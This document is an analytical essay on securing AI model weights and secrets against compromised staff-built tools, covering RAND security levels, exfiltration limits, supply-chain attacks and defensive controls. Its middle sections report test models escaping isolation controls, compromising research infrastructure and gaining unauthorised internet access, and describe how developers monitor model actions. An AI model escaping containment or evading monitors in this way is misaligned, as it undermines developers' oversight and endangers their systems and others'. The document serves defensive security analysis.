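Watching staff more closely is the obvious response to these risks, but it has drawbacks, including false alarms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company has 5,000 employees and two of them are stealing. If its monitoring flags 90% of thieves and only 1% of honest people, which would be very good, it will flag about 50 honest employees and, on average, 1.8 thieves. Only roughly one flagged person in 29 will be a thief. Such software would struggle with questions like those the OpenAI engineer allegedly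 asked, because new hires and assistants routinely ask where meetings take place.

Monitoring may also make people behave worse. In a 2022 *Harvard Business Review* article, Chase Thiel and colleagues described an experiment in which 200 American workers had a chance to cheat on a set of tasks. Those told they were under surveillance cheated more. The researchers think that people who feel watched also feel less responsible for their own conduct. Petty cheating in an experiment is much less serious than stealing trade secrets, and monitoring wouldn't deter or provoke a professional spy, though most insiders aren't spies.

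Staff who dislike being watched can also move their work to tools the company doesn't monitor. Haag and Eckhardt expected bans on shadow IT to drive it into hiding, and heavy monitoring of approved tools could easily do the same. An engineer who knows that security reads every prompt she types into the company's agent may start using a personal account for embarrassing questions, and later whenever it is convenient. Monitoring that catches a thief copying documents would also catch an employee collecting evidence of a safety problem for a regulator, which gives AI developers another reason to be careful with it.

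CERT takes the concern seriously enough to include "positive incentives", such as fair treatment and support from managers, among its 22 practices, alongside several kinds of monitoring. The concern applies much less to recording what tools do. A log showing that the dashboard's token stopped a run at 3 a.m., and which colleague pressed the button, is far less intrusive than software that reads employees' messages, and it would have immediately cleared the engineer in the example.

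## Whether a compromised tool can lead to model weights

An attacker who takes over the engineer's dashboard can do whatever her token allows. Tools like hers put model weights in greater danger than before only if at least one of them gives an attacker a realistic chance of copying the weights.

Weights are worth stealing because they hold the result of a very expensive training run, and the developer can't see what a thief does with a copy. Google DeepMind (2025) notes that whoever has the weights can also remove most of the model's safeguards. The developer can't cut off access to a stolen copy the way it can close the account of a customer who keeps asking for help with a cyberattack.

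A company can't keep its weights in one isolated place, because it uses them all day. Fierce Network's *Model weights are the heart of AI’s intelligence* lists five settings in which RAND's researchers think weights need protecting: training, research, use by the company's own staff, the service that customers reach over the internet, and copies that run on a customer's premises. In each setting, some people and programs have to read the weights, including the servers that answer questions, the engineers who keep those servers running, and researchers who study what happens inside a model. No AI developer appears to publish how many people have this access.

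Most staff never need access to the weights, and neither do most of the tools they build. If the recruiter's page used the company's model to summarise a CV, it would send text to a server and get text back, as a customer's app does. An attacker who took over the page could query the model at the company's expense, but to steal the weights they would still have to reach a system that stores them.

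### RAND's attackers and levels

Most discussion of how well companies protect weights uses the scale in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues. The report sorts 38 distinct kinds of attack into nine categories and estimates which attackers could manage each one. *Picking AI's Brain*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, lists running unauthorised code and compromising existing credentials among the categories. These two cover poisoned packages and forgotten tokens. Other attacks, such as getting into the building or recruiting an employee as a spy, don't need a tool. Nevo and colleagues warn that strong security against one category doesn't protect a company from the rest, so a developer could delete every staff-built dashboard and still lose its weights.

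*Securing AI Model Weights* describes five classes of attacker, distinguished by the people, time and money each can put into one operation, and defines a security level for each class.

| Security level | Attackers it should probably stop | Rough resources of such an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | amateurs | one person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | professionals looking for easy targets | one person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
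| SL3 | criminal syndicates and insiders | ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | routine operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, years, up to $1 billion |

Criminals such as TeamPCP probably belong around level 3, as does Linwei Ding, who took Google's files using an employee's access. The North Korean group suspected of the Axios attack may well be at level 4. Small tools probably matter most for attackers in the middle of the table. Amateurs would rarely get from a compromised dashboard to the weights, and a state with a billion dollars to spend has other ways in, though it would probably still use an easy one.

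Level 5 is still an aim, and no company can buy it yet. SecurityWeek reported in 2024 that the RAND team thought existing methods were unlikely to secure future models that have to interact with the internet. Google's framework uses RAND's numbering, but the version described in iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection* went no higher than level 4, which Google reserved for models that could do all the work of any of its teams improving AI.

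### Two hundred tools and one bad one

Tools differ in how easily attackers can take them over and in what they open. When the chances are small, a company's yearly risk of losing its weights is very close to

$$\sum_i p_i\,q_i$$

where $p_i$ is the chance that attackers take over tool $i$ in a year, and $q_i$ is the chance that the takeover leads them to the weights. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company has 200 small tools, each with a 0.5% chance of a takeover, independently of the others, and that each takeover has a 0.1% chance of leading to the weights. Attackers then get at least one tool in about 63% of years, but they get the weights in only about 0.1%.

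If somebody gives one of the 200 tools such wide access that a takeover would have a 50% chance of leading to the weights, that tool alone adds $0.005\times0.5$, or 0.25%, as much as 500 ordinary tools. The yearly risk rises to about 0.35%. Deleting the other 199 tools would only lower it to 0.25%, while cutting this one back to ordinary access would return it to 0.1%. So a company learns little about the risk to its weights from counting its tools unless it also knows what each one can access.

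The 0.1% could come from three obstacles that each stop nine attackers in ten: reaching a system that stores weights, getting approval to copy them, and getting the copy out unnoticed. If researchers use a tool to load weights for their experiments, it already has access to such a system, and the chance rises to 1%. If the tool is also allowed to copy weights without approval, the chance is 10%. These are probably underestimates, because an attacker skilled enough to get past one obstacle is more likely than average to get past the next.

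Independence is the least realistic assumption, since tools share packages. In the extreme case, all 200 contain the same package and fall together, with a 0.5% chance each year. The chance that attackers get any tool in a given year drops from 63% to 0.5%. When it does happen, though, they have 200 chances to reach the weights, and if those chances are separate, the probability that at least one succeeds is

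$$1-(1-0.001)^{200}\approx 0.18$$

The yearly risk to the weights is 0.5% of that, or about 0.09%, which is hardly different from before. But the company now has, on average, 199 quiet years for each disastrous one, so it could learn almost nothing about its risk from ten years without an incident.

Two other kinds of dependence do change the average. Access from several tools can add up, for example when they hold the tokens of both people whose approval a rule requires. If controlling all 200 tools at once gave attackers a 40% chance of reaching the weights instead of 18%, the yearly risk would be 0.2%, the same as for 400 unconnected tools. The risk falls, however, if the same barrier stands between every tool and the weights. If the 0.1% is the chance that this barrier has a hole, 200 attempts are no better than one, and the yearly risk in the extreme case above is one in 200,000. A single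 strong barrier around the weights can therefore greatly reduce the risk, provided that it works.

### Separate networks and slow exits

The usual barrier is network separation. The computers that store weights and the computers that staff use for daily work can connect to each other only through a few controlled gateways. A gateway might let the dashboard request a list of training runs and block every other request. An attacker who took over the dashboard could then use that gateway only to request the list.

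OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) describes changes to the company's research networks so that a takeover of one job, or of one service that supports it, should not by itself open the internet or other internal networks. The company says it also removed shared services that might be vulnerable and reduced standing privileges, which are permissions that an account has all the time and not just when it needs them. An author's old token, left in a forgotten dashboard, is an example of a standing privilege.

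OpenAI made these changes after an earlier barrier had failed. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, models that the company was testing for hacking ability in July, with reduced safeguards, got round the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of its research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face. This was a harsh test, because the models were very capable and started from inside. But an estimate made at OpenAI in June of how likely an attacker was to cross from one internal system to another would probably have been too low, and other companies' estimates may be too low as well.

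Limits on outgoing data are a second barrier, and they work because weights are large. If a copy has size $S$ and the network lets data out at a rate $r$, the copy needs a time of

$$t=\frac{S}{r}$$

If a company limits outbound data to one megabyte a second, copying out one terabyte of model weights takes about 11.6 days. The limit doesn't prevent the theft, but it gives the company that long to notice and stop it.

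An incident at OpenAI in September gives some idea of how quickly a company might react. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and that OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1. According to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), monitors noticed within 15 minutes, a person began checking three minutes later, and staff stopped the work after two and a half hours. At one megabyte a second, about nine gigabytes could have left in that time, which is less than 1% of a terabyte and practically useless to a thief. However, that agent was only putting questions to an outside chatbot, and OpenAI was watching its models unusually closely that month. A careful human thief using an employee's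 account might take much longer to spot.

The limit also has to cover the whole network. If ten exits each allow a megabyte a second, the 11.6 days fall to just over one. A smaller model, or a compressed copy of somewhat lower quality, also takes less time.

Some systems can't work under such a limit. If a million people are reading a model's answers at once, and each receives 400 bytes of text a second, the servers send out 400 megabytes a second, enough to carry a terabyte in about 42 minutes. This is one reason the public service is so much harder to protect than a storage system. Staff dashboards are easy to limit, because a page listing stalled runs only needs to send a few kilobytes at a time, and nobody would notice a tight limit on it.

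### What the developers have published

Anthropic has written more about internal tools than any other developer. It set out its plans in October 2024 while preparing for ASL-3, a security standard for models that could be dangerous in the wrong hands, and Anthropic (2026) still lists them on its page of policy updates. The company planned to automatically scan for and inventory all the software components it uses in development and deployment, check incoming packages, require proof of where they came from, and let only approved software run on staff computers. Researchers would get easy-to-use tools "without direct access to model weights", and barriers between types of asset would limit how far an attack could spread.

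That comes close to directly addressing the worry about small tools. Giving researchers a good official tool with no access to weights lowers $q$ for everything they would otherwise have built themselves. But Anthropic called the descriptions non-binding, and wrote them when its staff were building far fewer tools with agents than they do now. An inventory of components would list the packages inside the engineer's dashboard only if the scan found the dashboard. The plans also don't specify how a rule that only approved software may run would apply to a script an agent has just written.

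Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard in May 2025 to cover fewer insiders. Until then, the standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders, as well as any insider working for a state. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* counted insiders as sophisticated if they had, or could request, access to systems that process weights. The standard therefore covered recruiters without that access, but not the engineers whose tools would be most valuable to an attacker. It is hard to tell whether it covered an outside criminal who hijacked one of those engineers' tools, since the criminal would have an insider's access without being an insider.

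Leaving out people whose jobs require access to the weights isn't necessarily careless, because they are much harder to stop than people whose jobs don't. A company that admits to a gap is also more useful to outsiders than one that promises to cover everything. Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026. The version in force since July, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), is built around recommendations for the industry, a roadmap of safety goals and regular risk reports, and covers the ASL levels in an appendix.

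By contrast, the April version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) raises the security bar for models that people could misuse to a new "Security Level 2+". According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis in the newsletter Frontier Risk, the new level adds measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups to RAND's level 2. The analysis welcomes the change but criticises the framework for still relying heavily on Google's own judgement, with little outside accountability.

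OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, is the company's official account of how it meets the Californian and European rules. Its listed protections for unreleased weights include encryption, monitoring, detailed logs and approval by more than one person. OpenAI also screens staff, watches for unusual activity, and runs models in isolated environments that restrict outgoing traffic by default. The framework lists these environments under insider threats, so OpenAI, too, treats a model partly as an insider. The listed measures don't mention staff-built tools, software inventories or dependencies, but they are only a selection, and OpenAI was already protecting its staff's devices against bad packages by May 2026.

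In November, OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which explains its safeguards for research, use by employees, and release to the public. Employee use is the stage that concerns internal tools. According to 日本時事新聞, the models employees use can reach the internet, Slack, and the company's source code and infrastructure, which OpenAI calls a big change in risk. OpenAI monitors everything these models do, looking especially for data leaving the company. It also expects employees who use Codex to run Auto-Review, which picks out actions that look risky and sends them back to the user.

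These safeguards address what a model might do, but a finished tool usually isn't a model. While Codex is building the engineer's dashboard, OpenAI's monitors can detect it requesting a token or opening a repository. If a poisoned package starts using the dashboard's token two months after the dashboard goes into use, there is no model activity to monitor. A dashboard that called a model every time somebody opened it would produce a little activity to monitor. Other security systems should be watching the token, but OpenAI's account of the stage mostly covers models.

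### What California and the EU require

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) applies in full to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. These developers must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". This wording covers insiders and sabotage, and small tools with write access could increase the risk of sabotage. The law sets no minimum security standard, but developers must follow the framework they publish. They may redact whatever would endanger their own cybersecurity.

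The law requires developers to report unauthorised access to a model's weights, or theft of them, as a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a thief copied the weights through a staff dashboard and kept them on a server, that rule alone wouldn't oblige the developer to tell the state. The law also doesn't cover staff-built tools or dependencies, so the public won't learn from it how often attackers have used small tools to get closer to weights.

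The EU's rules address the problem more directly. The safety and security chapter of its *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is voluntary, since developers can show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act, but the European Commission has been able to enforce the act's rules on these models since August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). ASIS, an association of security professionals, summarizes what the chapter asks for as "an adequate level of cybersecurity" over a model's whole life. To guard against insiders, the code asks for background checks, training, isolated environments that keep a model from copying itself out, and checks for tampered training data.

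Under the code, developers should also authorise only the people and software that need access to unreleased weights, and review the software interfaces through which anyone can reach them. A researcher's home-made script for loading weights would fall under that rule, however few people use it. The dashboard of stalled runs wouldn't, unless its token gave more access than its author thinks. This fits the arithmetic well, because the rule covers the one tool in 200 that matters and excludes harmless ones such as the canteen menu. But it only works if the company knows which tools can reach the weights, and a tool that nobody has listed could escape review.

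In its October 2026 proposals, OpenAI asked governments to go further and require developers, and the companies that host or use AI, to secure the systems they control. It listed weak access controls and underfunded maintenance among decades-old problems. Both would apply to a forgotten internal tool, though OpenAI was writing about software in general.

### Stealing code and keys first

However, attackers don't have to get the weights in the first break-in. They can take something smaller from a tool and use it later, and barriers designed to slow the transfer of terabytes hardly delay them. At one megabyte a second, copying out a program of 512,000 lines, the size of the leaked Claude Code source, would take about 20 seconds if each line averaged 40 bytes, and copying a key would take no noticeable time.

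Some of what leaks this way is valuable in its own right. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (July 2026) extends the five security levels for weights to the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better. It describes 44 kinds of attack and matches five "insight security levels" to the same five classes of attacker. Know-how is harder to protect than weights because it is spread over source code, documents, messages, experiments and people's heads, and somebody can sometimes pass it on in a short conversation or pick it up from a screen. But RAND suggests that most leading developers may already be taking the measures needed at the lower levels.

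A small tool can itself contain this kind of secret. A competitor who saw the charts Aidan McLaughlin uses at OpenAI to test his hunches about training data would learn which hunches were right. An attacker could copy the charts without crossing any barrier to a weight store, so $q$ hardly matters. The thief would still need the computers and money to train a model, but a rival company or a state may have both. For such attackers, the strong conclusion should probably be about secrets in general and not only weights.

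Stolen code and keys can also make a later theft of weights more likely. Code can show an attacker how a company's checks work, as the Claude Code leak did, and a key can stay useful for months, as LiteLLM's master key did. For the 200 ordinary tools in the example, suppose that one theft of source code makes every later takeover five times as likely to lead to the weights. The yearly risk then rises from 0.1% to 0.5%, which is more than the badly connected tool caused. Nobody knows whether five is a reasonable figure. Attackers may have taken code from several developers in 2026, and the companies that commented said the weights were safe, but a theft that needs a year of preparation wouldn't have shown up yet.

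Stolen code can also do harm for longer than stolen keys. Once OpenAI had replaced the credentials exposed in the TanStack attack, the old ones were useless. A company can't replace its source code that way and has to wait for the stolen copy to go out of date. That may happen quickly at a developer where agents rewrite so much of the code, but it probably happens more slowly for the systems that guard the weights. A company that has lost code through a small tool should therefore check whether any of those systems depend on outsiders not knowing how they work.

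## Controls, and what each one costs

A company can protect the few tools that lead to its weights only if it knows which tools those are. It can find out by keeping a register that lists each internal tool with a named owner, the secrets it uses, and an expiry date. On that date, the company switches off the tool's web address and token unless the owner confirms that people still need it. The register mainly addresses the second premise, that many tools have one owner and nobody else who has read the code, because a tool whose owner has left stops running on its expiry date.

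FutureSearch, an AI company, has published a timeline of the March attack on LiteLLM that makes a good case for expiry dates on internal tools. A code editor on a company laptop started a tool with "legacy" in its name, which installed its dependencies each time it ran. The tool fetched the malicious version of LiteLLM six minutes after the attackers uploaded it. The laptop then froze, which helped expose the attack. Retiring the old tool would have protected the laptop, though it might also have delayed the discovery of the attack.

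Clark (2026), director of threat research at the security company Sysdig, recommends an inventory of AI gateways in particular. Clark warns in *CVE-2026-42208* that teams often set up LiteLLM and similar programs outside normal security review, sometimes with valuable keys and no monitoring.

Filling in an entry takes a few minutes, and the larger cost comes when a dashboard goes dark on the morning somebody needs it. In return, expiry dates stop the number of tools from growing without limit. Suppose staff build 7,500 tools a year, each with a 90-day limit, and owners renew a fifth of them at each deadline. The average tool then lasts $90/(1-0.2)=112.5$ days, and the number running levels off at about

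$$7500\times\frac{112.5}{365}\approx 2300$$

Without expiry dates, it would grow by up to 7,500 a year.

A register that relies on a form will miss the recruiter's page, because she doesn't think of it as something to register. It is better to build the register into the system that issues access tokens, since a tool that can do much damage nearly always has one. If the system requires an owner's name and a date before it issues a token, staff register their tools as they build them.

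### Secrets that expire

Narrow, short-lived secrets address the fifth premise, that small tools have access worth stealing. The master key in the October attack on LiteLLM still worked 136 days after it leaked. A 90-day limit would have disabled it 46 days before the attacker used it, even though nobody revoked it. Narrower permissions on the GitHub token behind it would have limited the damage. Jensen and Wang add that GitHub treats this kind of token as having already passed two-factor login, so the extra check before sensitive changes didn't apply.

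Expiry also helps when a company doesn't know that a key has leaked and so can't revoke it promptly. LiteLLM describes a fault from March 2026 that could copy API keys, in readable form, into usage logs and the records that engineers use to trace problems.

The publishing token that attackers stole from LiteLLM in March was also long-lived. PyPI's incident report on LiteLLM recommends Trusted Publishing, in which the registry gives a project's pipeline a short-lived token for each release. LiteLLM has since adopted it. Trusted Publishing would probably have stopped the March upload, but it did not help in October, because the attacker controlled the pipeline that receives the tokens.

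Short-lived secrets take work to set up, since every tool needs a way to request a new one, and if the service that issues them fails, all the tools fail too. Secrets with narrow permissions are a nuisance during development because the coding agent keeps running into permission errors. Revoking a key may break things that nobody knew depended on it. But cleaning up after an attack is far more disruptive. According to LiteLLM's *v1.83.0* announcement, releases stopped for a week after the March attack. Replacing the leaked master key in May might have broken one experimental platform for an afternoon.

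### Waiting before installing

Pinned versions and a minimum release age address the fourth premise, that attackers come in through dependencies. Creating a lockfile is nearly free, yet many people don't use one. According to PyPI, machines downloaded the malicious March versions of LiteLLM about 119,000 times in two and a half hours. At the usual rate of about 1,700 installs a minute, there would have been some 260,000 installs in that time. PyPI concludes that 40–50% of installs fetched whatever version was newest. (PyPI runs the registry, so its figures are probably more reliable than the 40 minutes and 47,000 downloads in other accounts.)

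A minimum release age also protects people who haven't pinned anything. An engineer sets it once for her whole computer, and the delay, three days in PyPI's example, gives researchers and the registry's staff time to find malware. The table applies the rule to six malicious releases, including a version of a library from the communications company Telnyx that the March attackers also poisoned.

| Malicious release | Time before removal or discovery | One-day rule | Seven-day rule |
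|---|---|---|---|
| Axios, March 2026 | about 3 hours | blocks it | blocks it |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | about 2.5 hours | blocks it | blocks it |
| Telnyx, March 2026 | about 3.7 hours | blocks it | blocks it |
| Mistral's Python package, May 2026 | about 3 hours | blocks it | blocks it |
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | about 2 hours | blocks it | blocks it |
| XZ Utils, 2024 | about 5 weeks | no help | no help |

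In these cases, waiting seven days is no better than waiting one. A longer wait should help more with obscure packages, where malware takes longer to find and may never make the news.

If everybody waited to install new releases, there would be fewer victims like FutureSearch to raise the alarm. This weakens the control but doesn't defeat it, because security companies, like the one that reported the October version, examine new releases whether or not anyone has installed them.

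### The April flaw and the exception for security fixes

Waiting to install updates also delays security fixes. In April 2026, LiteLLM fixed a serious flaw in its gateway. Anyone who could contact the gateway could run database commands through it without a valid key, and the database held the keys to the operating company's accounts with model providers. LiteLLM learned of the flaw through its bug bounty programme and released the fix before announcing the problem.

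The Hacker News (2026) dates the fixed version to April 19. Clark gives the rest of the sequence. LiteLLM published an advisory on its own GitHub page on April 20. GitHub added the advisory to its global database, which feeds automatic alerts, at 16:17 UTC on April 24. Sysdig saw the first attack 36 hours and seven minutes later, at 04:24 UTC on April 26. The attacker immediately targeted the tables that hold keys, but Sysdig saw no sign that anyone used a stolen key.

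With a seven-day rule and no exceptions, a company couldn't have installed the fix until April 26, the day of the attack. A three-day rule would have allowed it on April 22, two days before the alerts went out, and would still have blocked every release in the table except XZ Utils. But that would have been soon enough only because LiteLLM released the fix a week before the attack. If the attack had come one day after the fix, even a three-day rule would have been too slow.

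Exempting security fixes from the wait is more reliable. Dependabot and Renovate, two programs that propose updates to a project's dependencies, do this by default, according to PyPI. In April, they could have proposed the LiteLLM fix as soon as the advisory reached their databases, while the seven-day rule held back other new versions. The exception wouldn't have let in the October malware, because no advisory named that version as a fix.

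Somebody still has to act on the proposal. The alert went out at 9:17 a.m. San Francisco time on Friday, April 24, and the attack came on Saturday evening. Unless it had staff working at the weekend, a company had one working day to notice the alert, find every gateway that ran LiteLLM, test the new version and install it. If a dashboard's owner had left, the proposal would sit unread.

The exception also needs limits, since an attacker can describe a poisoned release as an urgent fix. It should depend on an advisory rather than the release's own description, and cover only the version the advisory names. Someone should check the advisory too, particularly if it is only minutes old. Clark's advice to keep gateways off the open internet would make all of this less urgent, because an attacker would first have to get into the company's network.

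LiteLLM (2026) now assumes that attackers use AI to study each release and identify the flaw it fixes, without waiting for an advisory. If that is right, an exception that starts with the advisory comes too late. In April, the fix was public for five days before the automatic alerts went out.

LiteLLM responded by giving customers a fix privately before publishing it. On October 6, it began distributing the fix for a different critical flaw to its enterprise customers, the only users affected, and it published the fix on October 27. Until then, staff had to build, test and publish every release twice, and the release engineers spent most of three weeks backporting, or copying repairs into older versions. LiteLLM kept it private a week longer than planned because the company struggled to make sure every customer knew about the fix and had installed it. The company says the workload isn't sustainable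 and plans a better permanent system.

Pinning has the opposite problem from installing too early, because old versions stay in use. After the April flaw, LiteLLM recommended version 1.83.10. In early December, that version was still the second most downloaded of the past three months, with 8.9 million downloads, according to pepy.tech's *litellm* page. It lacks the fix, released in version 1.84.0, for a later flaw that could have let strangers reach the gateway's management functions. Many of those downloads probably went to programs that don't run the gateway and so aren't exposed. A pin is safe only while somebody keeps updating it. Doing this for several hundred small tools is dull work that a coding agent could do well, as long as someone checks that the tools still run.

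### Proof of where a package was built

*SLSA* (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is an open standard for recording how software was built. At build level 1, a package comes with a record of how it was made. At level 2, a hosted build service signs the record, and at level 3, the service also prevents builds from interfering with one another or reaching the signing key. Like pinning, SLSA addresses the fourth premise.

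PyPI's *LiteLLM* page for version 1.83.7 has a record listing the automated process that built the release and the repository that ran it, "project-releaser", which is separate from LiteLLM's source code repository. The same process built the malicious October version, so that version's record would presumably have looked the same as earlier ones.

LiteLLM's customers couldn't have demanded such a record in March, because the company adopted Trusted Publishing only after that attack.

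Adventures in Nodeland's *Why “Trusted Publishing” Can’t Save Us from Social Engineering* (2026) argues that a provenance record shows who published a package but not whether that person meant to. The attackers who deceived Axios's maintainer also approached the essay's author, who was too busy to install their software. The essay calls provenance "worse than useless" when an attacker controls a maintainer's computer, because it makes malware look trustworthy. That is an overstatement, because an attacker who has to go through the project's pipeline leaves more traces and may face an approval step, as the October attacker did at LiteLLM. Still, a valid record shouldn't exempt a new version from the waiting period.

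Proof of origin takes publishers little work once their pipeline produces it. Companies that require it have more to do, because many packages have no record and staff must decide which of them to allow. An AI developer could also require its own tools to come from its own pipeline, which would stop a thief from replacing an engineer's dashboard with a copy built on a stolen laptop. The engineer would then have to use the pipeline even for a tool she made in an afternoon, so it needs to be quick.

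### Review in proportion to reach

The same essay proposes requiring a second maintainer to approve every release of the most-downloaded 0.1% of packages. It addresses the objection that many important projects have only one maintainer by arguing that such projects already endanger everyone who uses them. The rule would probably have stopped the Axios attackers, who controlled one maintainer's account, but it would not have stopped the October attacker at LiteLLM, who had two engineers' tokens.

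Downloads are a decent measure of a public package's reach, since its code may run on each machine that downloads it. For an internal tool, a better measure is what its token gives access to, and a company can use that to decide which tools a person should review carefully. This addresses the second premise directly. It also addresses the third, that unread code has more flaws, for the tools where flaws could do the most harm.

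Suppose a company has 500 small tools, each changed four times a month, and a colleague needs 20 minutes to read a change properly. Reading every change takes about 667 hours a month, the work of about four full-time engineers. If only 25 of the tools can load weights, write to training data or control training runs, reading their changes takes about 33 hours. An AI reviewer can check changes to the other tools.

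The main risk in this arrangement is that a tool's access can grow without any change to its code. If the engineer gives her read-only dashboard a token that can also stop runs, a reviewer who sees only the code won't notice the change. A request for wider access should therefore trigger a human review, even if the code is the same.

### Running tools in isolation

An isolated tool runs in a sandbox, an environment where it can use only approved files and network connections. The engineer's dashboard could contact only the system that schedules training runs. If one of its packages were malicious, the malware would have access to one read-only token and would have trouble sending it anywhere. Isolation reduces the access assumed in the fifth premise.

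Isolation has to cover building a tool as well as running it. The TanStack malware at OpenAI ran on employees' devices. If a coding agent installs packages directly on an engineer's laptop, malware in them can run there before the finished dashboard is isolated.

After the March attack, LiteLLM moved its security scans and tests into isolated environments and its release process into a separate repository. If it had done this earlier, the poisoned scanner probably couldn't have read the publishing token. In October, the attacker held the token of the organisation's owner, who could change the settings that enforced such separation.

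Isolation annoys people trying to get something working, because each new data source needs permission and errors are harder to investigate. The agent also still has to download packages from somewhere. A company can supply them from an internal copy of the package registry, which can also hold back new versions. If the network blocked other sources, every device would get the waiting period at once, which might have prevented the gap in OpenAI's phased rollout.

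### Replacing packages with AI-written code

In response to the March attack, OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy questioned how heavily software relies on outside packages. *Andrej Karpathy Warns of "Software Horror" After Massive Python Supply Chain Attack* reports that he suggested developers use a language model to reproduce simple functions in their own code.

Replacing a small dependency with code kept in the project is more practical than it sounds, according to *PyPI supply chain attack via litellm and the dependency risk problem*, a blog post from the day after the attack. A medium-sized machine-learning project can easily have more than 200 indirect dependencies, and attackers can't use a registry to poison code for reading a settings file if that code is part of the project. In the earlier example of a dashboard with 155 packages, replacing one of the engineer's five chosen packages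 with twenty lines of code would remove up to 31 packages, counting the package itself, the 6 it depends on, and the 24 that those depend on. Using its own code to connect to Mistral's service protected LiteLLM in this way in May.

Critics object that replacing outside packages with in-house code leaves a company with more code that has only one owner. When someone finds a flaw in a popular package, an advisory identifies it and a program proposes the fix, but nobody issues advisories for a function in one engineer's dashboard. Forty dashboards may contain slightly different versions of that function, each needing its own fix. Combining them into one shared library creates a dependency again, though one the company controls.

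Small functions can also fail when people reuse them. LiteLLM had written its own function for hiding passwords in logs. In August 2026, a one-line change began sending it a new kind of record, whose copies roughly doubled in size with every retry. In September, one customer's servers repeatedly ran out of memory. LiteLLM says the function was correct for its original inputs. It released a fix within two days of the first crashes, faster than most owners of a neglected dashboard would.

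The blog post supports replacing packages only when their logic is simple, and keeping those that are too complex or too well audited to replace. That seems the right compromise. An engineer can reasonably replace a package if the new code is short enough to read in a few minutes and doesn't handle passwords, encryption or files from strangers. A release-age rule weakens the case for replacement. If the rule already stops nine poisoned releases in ten, replacing a package prevents only a tenth as many attacks as it would without the rule, but the company still has just as much extra code to maintain.

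### Safeguards that people avoid

All these measures slow people down, and Haag and Eckhardt's argument about bans applies to them too. If registering a dashboard takes two days, some engineers will run it from their laptops without telling anyone.

LiteLLM relaxed the approval rule in the week of the October attack, a well-documented example of haste weakening a safeguard. The trial of private fixes had doubled the work on each release during the same weeks. LiteLLM doesn't blame the trial for the relaxed rule, but the extra work probably added to the pressure. If so, one security measure helped to weaken another. Managers loosened the rule openly, so this isn't a case of staff going around it.

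No published study seems to compare an easy approved path with a ban on staff-built tools. The indirect evidence favours making safety the default. Lockfiles are free, but each project must choose to use them, and up to half of LiteLLM's installs in March fetched the newest version. The share of people without a lockfile may be smaller, because busy pipelines install repeatedly. Once a fix for a critical flaw was available to LiteLLM's enterprise customers, getting them all to install it was the hardest part of the trial. A company-wide waiting period works without any action by the person installing a package.

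A calculation with invented numbers shows when a strict rule does better. Suppose a strict review removes 90% of the risk from each tool that goes through it, while an easy path with a login page and an expiring read-only token removes 70%. If 5% of tools bypass the easy path, about $0.05+0.95\times0.3\approx0.34$ of the original risk remains. If a share $h$ of tools bypass the strict review, what remains is

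$$h+0.1\,(1-h)$$

This is lower than 0.34 only if $h$ is below about 26%. The strict rule is therefore better if at least three quarters of tools go through it.

A company can make the strict rule for its most valuable systems nearly impossible to avoid by enforcing it in those systems rather than in each tool. An engineer can hide a script from the security team, but the script can't load weights if the weight store accepts only tokens that a second person has approved. Tools that don't use these systems, such as a recruiter's page or the canteen menu, can then go live in five minutes.
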